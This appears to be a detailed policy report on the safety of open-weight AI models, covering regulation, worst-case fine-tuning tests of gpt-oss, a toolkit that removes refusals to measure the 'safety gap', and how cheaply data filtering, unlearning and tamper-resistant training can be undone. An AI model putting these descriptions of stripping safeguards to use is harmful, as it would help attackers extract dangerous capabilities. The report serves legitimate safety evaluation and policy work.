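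The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attackers, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the licence is open. Closed models below the threshold are not subject to these duties either, so the exemption reduces open-weight developers' paperwork but not the testing they must do. CFG adds that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, accounts for how hard models are to monitor after release and encourages open-weight developers to add safeguards before release and document their models clearly.

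The threshold may matter more than the exemption. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, 3% below the threshold, and that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. The true figure for V4-Pro could easily be above the threshold. If the estimate is right, V4-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of spring 2026, was not automatically subject to the EU's testing duties, although the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

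Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider under the EU rules, with duties of their own, once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For V4-Pro, that would be about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, more than Epoch's estimate for the entire training of DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who do it will almost never exceed the threshold.

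A Chinese national standards committee issued the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues (who call it version 2.0 in one passage but cite the text of 3.0), its guidance on open models is that developers and open-source communities should write shared rules, warn users about risks and their own responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. Such warnings cost little compared with testing for dangerous capabilities. The Next Web reports that, in the view of Graham Webster of Stanford University, China's rules concentrate more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

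In the United States, the White House's voluntary testing framework originally excluded open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that it covered only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, which would go through a 30-day government review before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out to Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, so the exemption could favour Chinese competitors. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reported preparations to include powerful open-weight models. It is unclear whether the final framework includes them. The government finalised it in August but had not published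 it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The US government can still test open-weight models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then a bad result can only warn people. Such warnings may also become rarer. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report, says that the centre, now renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. If the centre doesn't resume publishing, a developer that skips its own tests runs less risk of a US government report exposing the problems it missed.

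## What testing does an irreversible release call for?

Testing a model exactly as it ships doesn't separate ignorance from refusal. A model that turns down 98 of 100 questions about making a virus more dangerous may know very little about viruses, or it may know a great deal and have learned not to share it. The difference matters less on a company's own service, where customers get the refusals along with the model, than after a release, when anyone who removes the refusals gets whatever knowledge was behind them.

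Google and Meta estimated the possible harm from Gemma and Llama 3 by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Tse and colleagues regard such results as a lower bound on what others could get from the weights. A worst-case fine-tuning test gives a better idea of the upper limit. In this test, the developer trains its own model towards misuse before release and measures what the altered version can do. The result is still an estimate, since a later attacker may have better methods.

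How hard the developer should test a model depends on who might attack it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and groups with as much money and expertise as the developer. They recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it, even though most people who download it are probably ordinary users, because those users can also download versions that others have altered.

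### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test like this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues at the company published the design and results. The test covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models could speed up AI research, but the team left that out because gpt-oss was not close to the company's threshold and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

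A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

The team trained the model in two ways, both based on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The first rewarded answers to unsafe requests, and it brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's general ability. The second was meant to make the model better at dangerous work. For biology, the model practised with a web browser and expert material, including exercises on spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text.

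The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what attackers might get from it through jailbreaks. The other comparisons were with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines the paper's results with a few from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes tests on the final version of the model rather than the nearly final one tested in the paper.

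| Test of the retrained gpt-oss | Against o3 | Against open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Above the experts' 20% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' joint 80% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the experts' 54% |
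| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher | Below the 36.4% of a strong expert |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | No overall comparison |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared | No expert baseline |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared | No expert baseline |

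The released model scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After it was retrained to remove the refusals, it scored higher than the experts. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability.

In cybersecurity the extra training hardly helped. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing gave it useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

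OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after the retraining. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The second conclusion depended on timing. When SecureBio ran its tests, the best open-weight model available for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Moonshot and Alibaba then released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Within a few weeks, these releases had made gpt-oss look less risky.

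In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) describe a broad consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for open models. The gpt-oss case shows why a developer also needs an absolute limit on risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend using both, because small increases can add up over successive releases.

#### How far to trust the result

Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with the others at their ordinary level. This overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, which strengthens their conclusion that its marginal risk was small.

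Other limits may have led the tests to understate what an attacker could do. The training sets were small, and the cyber set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with simple tools, although earlier research had shown that dividing a task among several AI agents can improve results. The team did not try putting back the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. This might not have helped an attacker much, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as the closed o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology data. Most of the tests also used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

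Before the release, three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the AI testing nonprofit METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations to OpenAI. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One recommendation that it only partly carried out was to give the model better supporting software in every test. This matters because attackers' software will keep improving. The weights of gpt-oss are the same as in August 2025, but someone who retrains them today can use newer methods and newer models to produce the training data. The test is therefore evidence of what attackers could do at the time, with a safety margin that nobody has measured.

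### The safety gap grows with the model

FAR.AI has built free software for a simpler version of the test. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much dangerous help a model gives with its safeguards in place and again after removing them. The difference is the safety gap. Their measure has two parts:

Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

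Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly on a benchmark covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but test related knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. Existing sets of such requests mostly covered ordinary crime, so the team wrote a new one with 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks.

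They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by further training or by editing the weights directly, without training. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%.

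If we assume 95% compliance for both, the smallest Llama model scores about 0.52 without safeguards and the largest about 0.81. With safeguards on, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception because it complied more often to begin with. A developer that tested only the shipped models would have seen almost no change in risk from the smallest to the largest. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

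The formula probably understates how much the gap grows. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest Llama's accuracy drops to 40% and the largest's to 80%, about twice as high.

The scores are still crude. A model that answers harmless biology questions well may answer dangerous ones poorly, and multiplying the score's two parts would hide that. Removing safeguards by further training also made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though less so in the larger models, while the direct edit did not make them worse. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering, and they could use only one of their removal methods on the 405-billion-parameter model.

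The toolkit is also less demanding than OpenAI's test, because it removes refusals without trying to teach the model anything new. For gpt-oss, the toolkit would have captured much of the difference. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Of these two, the toolkit would have missed only the effect of the browsing tool.

### Where to set the limit

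The framework by Tse and colleagues takes its danger levels from an earlier framework for frontier models in general, but applies them to open-weight models at a lower level of ability. Tse and colleagues base this choice on four dimensions.

- **Deployment environment** covers where people use the model and under what controls. After a release this could be anywhere, with no controls at all.
- **Threat source** covers whoever or whatever might cause the harm, including accidents. A release gives all four groups of attackers access at once.
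- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without added safeguards. For open weights, the developer should count what a well-resourced group could get by retraining.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A release can improve it, since defenders get the model too.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the limit should be, but the illustrative model in the previous section gives a rough idea. A tenth of the attempted harm got through on the developer's service and nine-tenths got through on downloaded copies, so a closed model could attract nine times as much attempted harm as an open one before the same amount got through. With weaker filters, the ratio would be much smaller.

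Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. Tse and colleagues write about the resilience of "the receiving society", but a file on Hugging Face becomes available in every society on the same day. A developer would judge resilience differently by looking at a well-defended bank than at a rural hospital with old software. The hospital seems the better guide, because attackers can choose their targets.

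The assessment puts each model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and altered versions, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. A developer that has tested only the shipped version can't justify a green rating. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as limiting access to vetted researchers or offering the model as a service while testing continues, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If the developer discovers that a model belongs in the red zone after publishing its weights, it can only help others prepare.

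Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any major change in training data, methods, tools or form of release. But they leave the choice of zone to an overall judgement, so two careful companies could put the same model in different zones. A company under commercial pressure could probably persuade itself that its model belongs in the green zone.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, agree that tests designed for closed models miss risks particular to open weights. They argue that tests have to match the risks of an open release. Of the 37 model families they checked, released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met the criteria they label PE1 to PE4. Irregular's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* summarises a paper on proportionality from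 the developer's side, where a test is proportionate if the risk justifies its burden in computing, staff effort and delay. The two ideas are compatible, because a permanent release can justify a heavier burden of testing.

### Opening access in stages

Thinking Machines, the American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed widening access to a model in stages to learn more about it before releasing the weights. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, recommends widening access only as far as the evidence supports. Defenders might use the model first, to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted groups could then retrain it on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone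 could download the weights. Release could stop at any of these stages.

Unlike ordinary access, the retraining stage shows what people manage to do with an altered model while the company can still stop them. (It also suits Thinking Machines commercially, since the company sells a retraining service called Tinker.) Monitoring reveals less about attackers who know that the weights are coming, because they can wait for the release. CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe* suggests stricter conditions for more capable models and, eventually, some weights that only verified users can get. Restricting access would work only as long as none of those users leaked the weights.

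Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, for a wide range of harms. It had four outside organisations look for problems such as help with weapons, danger to vulnerable users and attempts by the model to deceive its operators. The company also retrained both models to stop refusing and repeated the tests on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It found no dangerous help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Unlike OpenAI, it did not describe any extra training to make the models more capable of harm.

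It also published no scores from the retraining study, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Willison (2026) observed in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues published enough detail for readers to dispute their findings.

Inkling did little to test the staged approach. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were on Hugging Face at launch, the same day customers could start retraining the model on Tinker. The company's reason was that models at least as strong were already available. It has yet to say what evidence would justify moving a stronger model from one stage to the next, or what would stop the move. Until it does, outsiders can't easily tell a staged release from an ordinary launch schedule.

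### What the testing costs

No developer discussed here has published the full cost of a worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues mention a seven-figure dollar sum, but that is the computing budget of their hypothetical attacker, and OpenAI may have spent less. The following estimates are therefore rough. They assume $2 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor, and $500,000 a year for a researcher.

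| | Removing refusals only | Test like OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| Published details on computing | One machine with eight H100s; no running time | 2.1 million H100-hours for the model's original training; none given for the test |
| Assumed computing | One week | 5% to 25% of the original training |
| Estimated computing cost | About $2,700 | $210,000 to $1.05 million |
| Published details on staff | Four authors, who built the toolkit | Five authors, with help from many colleagues |
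| Assumed staff time | Two people for two weeks | Five people for three months |
| Estimated staff cost | About $38,000 | About $625,000 |
| Estimated total | About $41,000 | $0.8 million to $1.7 million |

The second total leaves out SecureBio's work and the biologists who wrote questions or set the human baselines. OpenAI used 19 scientists with doctorates for one baseline and 12 for another, but didn't publish their fees or hours. Thinking Machines didn't publish what it paid its four outside testers either.

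At the same price per hour, originally training gpt-oss-120b cost about $4.2 million. The simpler test would add about 1% to that, so a company that can train such a model can afford it. A test like OpenAI's would add 20% to 40%, which a small company might reasonably struggle to afford. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because computing costs grow with model size but staff costs don't have to.

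The simpler test is also hard to run on very large models. On a machine with eight H100s, the toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion weights. Inkling has 975 billion and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, so their developers would have to adapt the software or write their own. Dombrowski and colleagues think that support for compressed models could raise the limit past a trillion. Casper and colleagues note that the computing needed for tampering tests also makes it hard for others to check the thousands of models released on sites such as Hugging Face.

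There is just as little published information on delay. SecureBio had finished its analysis of gpt-oss before Kimi K2 came out in mid-July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, so testing began at least three weeks before release. OpenAI would have spent some of that time on other preparations anyway. Thinking Machines was still testing Inkling-Small when it announced the model in mid-July 2026, and released it by the end of the month.

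Waiting a few weeks to release the weights need not cost the developer much if it sells access to the model in the meantime, as Mistral did with Large 4 for 23 days.

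## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that they last?

A worst-case test estimates what a model could do after someone removes its safeguards, but the developer can also try to make them harder to remove. The illustrative model above suggests that durable safeguards, if they exist, are worth more to an open-weight developer than better filters. Researchers have tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to resist later alteration, and removing knowledge from a finished model. Filtering the training data has the best record so far, though the computing needed to undo it can cost less than $100.

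### Filtering the training data

If a model was never trained on a subject, removing its refusals won't expose any knowledge of that subject. An attacker has to add that knowledge, which takes suitable material and more training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full dataset and others on versions filtered to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with harmless questions on neighbouring subjects.

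Their filter has two stages. In the first, a program searched every training document for technical terms that a language model had picked out of 24,453 scientific papers on worrying subjects. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept. In the second stage, a small classifier judged the rest. Building and running this filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main set.

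With the strict filter, the model's score on one form of the test dropped from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the same as random guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions it dropped from 43% to 35.4%, still about ten points above guessing. The average score on four tests of general ability changed by only half a point.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident.

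Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models, though they lacked the facts, answered well when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find such material, a person could also find it without the model. The model may still help the person understand it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model with knowledge of the field may also use documents better than one without it. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

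These models were much weaker than current ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the questions in the standard version of the biology test, and they never trained any of the models to hold a conversation. They also caution that a different attack might have recovered more.

#### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss as well. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. But in the comparison with o4-mini mentioned earlier, Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of biological ability.

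The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn a great deal from half a dataset. A fact that appears in 20 papers will probably appear in about ten after the cut. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* would have let far less through, because it removed every document it flagged.

Gpt-oss is also much larger and more capable than the *Deep Ignorance* models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each document need stricter filtering. Several of OpenAI's tests involved finding mistakes in laboratory work, which depends partly on general reasoning, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* questions mostly tested factual knowledge.

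The comparison was also weaker. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without filtering, but gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models. If gpt-oss would have been better at biology than o4-mini with equal data, the comparison would hide the effect of OpenAI's filter. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the filtering to settle which explanation is right.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for general tendencies such as writing offensive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts appear in few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency almost anywhere in its training data. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's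 filter, for instance, had only a moderate effect.

#### What it costs to undo

A filter can also remove individual tokens from a document and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that this removes unwanted knowledge with less damage to everything else, and that filtering has a greater effect on larger models.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same effect of size in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. These models are useful in biotechnology but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually release their weights. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. In the larger models, this filtering made predictions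 about viral proteins markedly worse and hardly affected predictions about other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of the effects of viral mutations improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it, though the margin of error is wide.

The safeguard didn't last, because further training on the missing protein families restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also calculated that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Training a model ten times the size on the same amount of text would take about ten times as much computing, which would still be cheap.

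O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very much, but they expect the data to be harder to obtain. They used harmless papers and test questions that another team had spent more than $200,000 assembling, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. For proteins this obstacle is small, because public databases contain the missing sequences. A filter therefore protects best when the material it removes is hard to find elsewhere. Even then, a single group could remove that protection for everyone by publishing the altered weights.

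### Training the model to resist alteration

A developer can also simulate attacks on the model during training and adjust the weights so that the attacks achieve less. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method of this kind in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used it to restrict a model's knowledge about weapons and to protect its refusals, and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. They concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable".

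Qi and colleagues re-examined the method in December 2024 and got much less encouraging results. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the method struggled to resist further training, and the protected models became less fluent and lost unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues cite the re-examination as evidence that test results can depend heavily on the attacker's settings. A defence trained against a narrow set of attacks can do well in tests that resemble those attacks but fail against slightly different ones. The loss of fluency also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a damaged model may fail questions about weapons for the same reason it fails other questions.

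Other methods have the same problem. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test the defences, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because each step usually covers several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples.

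*TamperBench* (2026) tries to make such results comparable. It runs nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, and tunes each attack to each model. The tuning should make it harder for a defence to pass only because the tester chose the wrong attack settings.

The most promising recent result comes from building in resistance from the start. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on afterwards to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

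| Method | Tokens needed to undo it, 113 million weights | Tokens needed to undo it, about 1 billion weights | Rise in biology error score, about 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

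In the largest model, suppression made the safeguard about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone did. It also did less damage than unlearning or token filtering to the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject the model was meant to retain.

But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08%, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model trained on filtered documents, but it no longer had an advantage over token filtering.

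The two studies measured different things, so these token counts can't be compared directly with the much larger 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting when a model predicts medical text well again, which it may do by relearning vocabulary and style before it has learned many facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions. The 20-fold improvement is therefore a comparison within one experiment and doesn't show that suppression lasts longer than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

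### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject. One common method, RMU, changes the weights so that text on the subject produces meaningless patterns inside the model, while the model processes other text much as before. Circuit breaking, a related technique, redirects the model's internal activity when it processes harmful material.

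Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance*. Unlike filtering, it also made models resist answering when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Combining the two protected models against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attack that both trained the model further and put the relevant text in the prompt.

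Circuit breaking alone wore off quickly, even when the further training had nothing to do with biology. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* says that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, adding RMU to filtering raised the amount of text needed by only about half.

A likely reason is that the model still has the knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that many unlearning methods mainly suppress what a model says and leave much of its knowledge in place. An attacker then only has to restore access to that knowledge, which takes less training than teaching the subject from scratch.

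Two other approaches try to avoid this. Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a new model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The new model learned the permitted abilities without ever holding the hidden knowledge, and it resisted further training better than the model it imitated. The method requires training a second model, and they tested it only on models with up to 500 million weights.

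The other approach collects the knowledge in a small part of the weights during training, so that the developer can cut that part out before release. Maiwald and colleagues mention that, unlike filtering, this approach lets a single training run produce both a complete model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. This could suit mixed developers.

### What a developer gets for its money

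Filtering uses little computation. About 70% of what O'Brien and colleagues used went into building the filter, which a developer can reuse for later models. The computation needed to run the filter should also matter less for larger models, because the filter reads each document once, however large the model is.

But the 0.83% figure leaves out some costs. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 processors for about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per processor-hour. If training ran at 40% of the processors' top speed, it would have taken about 22,000 processor-hours, and the filtering run would have added about 13%. A developer could probably avoid much of this cost, since searching for words doesn't need expensive AI processors. The figure also excludes staff time and the labelled papers, which O'Brien and colleagues got from an existing dataset. A developer that wanted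 to filter a new subject might have to pay experts to label examples.

The larger financial risk is that the filter doesn't work. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer may discover this only at the end of a long training run and may then have to start again. Suppose a model costs $4.2 million to train, as gpt-oss did by the earlier estimate, and the filter costs 1% of that, or $42,000. A 5% chance of having to repeat the training adds an expected cost of $210,000, five times the cost of the filter. Trying the filter on a small model first would catch some mistakes, but the results could be misleading for a large model because the effect of filtering changes with size.

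A developer in that position may be tempted to release the model anyway. Unlearning and circuit breaking are more convenient, because the developer can apply them to the finished model and try again if they fail. But they are also easier to undo, so they add less protection after release.

Filtering can also make the product worse. The word search in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents, and a developer that filtered out cybersecurity material could lose customers who need help securing their software. But filtering should stop people who have neither the data nor the skill to retrain a model, and it may delay better-equipped attackers.

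### Who has reason to develop better methods?

Casper and colleagues argue that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. The research is a risky investment, and its reward is limited because even a successful method will resist only a certain amount of tampering. As with testing before release, most of the benefit would go to others.

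The published research fits this argument. *Deep Ignorance* came from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, which also contributed to the protein study, and *DETER* came from EPFL, a Swiss university. Tamirisa and colleagues used computing from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and publicly funded research facilities. Developers may do similar research without publishing it, so this doesn't prove that they neglect the problem.

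Companies also have reasons to pay for these safeguards. Casper and colleagues themselves think that imperfect safeguards are worth developing, because several together can reduce harm substantially. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering training data can protect closed models too. If an attacker gets past the service's filters, a model that lacks the knowledge can reveal less, and the company can still give trusted customers a separate library of sensitive material for the model to read. A developer that releases both open and closed models could therefore use one training-data filter for both.

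Weak incentives explain a lack of new methods better than a failure to use existing ones. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtering code, so other developers don't have to invent the technique. Moonshot found it worthwhile to filter a model whose weights it planned to release. A developer that trains frontier models and does no filtering can't easily blame the cost of computing, though it may have decided that the loss of useful knowledge or the risk of a failed training run outweighed the benefits.

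## Can the safety budgets of open-weight and closed developers be compared?

The safety budgets of open-weight and closed developers can't be compared for now, because developers disclose too little of what they spend. The estimates in the previous two sections give the cost of particular jobs, such as filtering a dataset, but not how many of those jobs a company does in a year. The figures that companies have published are partial, and most come from developers that keep their best models closed. Comparing even complete budgets would be misleading without an agreement on what counts as safety spending.

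### Money and computing power

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose its finances. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) therefore gives an unusually detailed account of what a closed developer spends. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion of that went to serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

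Anthropic's main costs are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety work presumably falls under at least two of these, since filters run while the model serves customers and safety training happens during development. All three draw on the same pool of computing, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides the pool, so readers can't work out safety's share from the totals.

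The filters' share of the $2.4 billion can be roughly estimated. If Anthropic had run the latest version, which adds about 1% to the computing a model needs, on all paid traffic, the filters would account for about $24 million. The first version, which added 23.7%, would account for about $460 million. The newer filters also did better in Anthropic's own tests, so a company can cut its spending on filters by a factor of almost 20 without reducing protection.

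Some safety costs never appear as spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* says that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, and any sales it lost by waiting don't appear in its accounts. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival labs that trained models on Claude's answers. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion it took in during the first nine months. Banning all those customers would cost far more than the filters, but the lost revenue would not count as safety spending.

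Companies sometimes announce a sum, but it may not be for safety in the narrow sense. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a $200 million commitment to study, with governments, how AI changes economies and societies. This research is worthwhile but does little to prevent a model from causing harm. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI didn't say in its answer how much of either sum would go to resilience, and the foundation's grants are separate from the company's own safety budget.

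How a company describes its safety spending also depends on the intended reader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety because it wants investors to see a fairly normal business. A company answering a survey from a safety organisation has the opposite incentive.

### Team sizes

In the survey for its Summer 2026 index, the institute asked companies to name the teams that work mainly on technical safety research and to estimate how many full-time technical staff each team has. Five of the nine companies returned the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* lists the other four as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

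| Company | Teams named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams or projects | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards and others | No number |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No number |
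| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Did not return the survey | No number |

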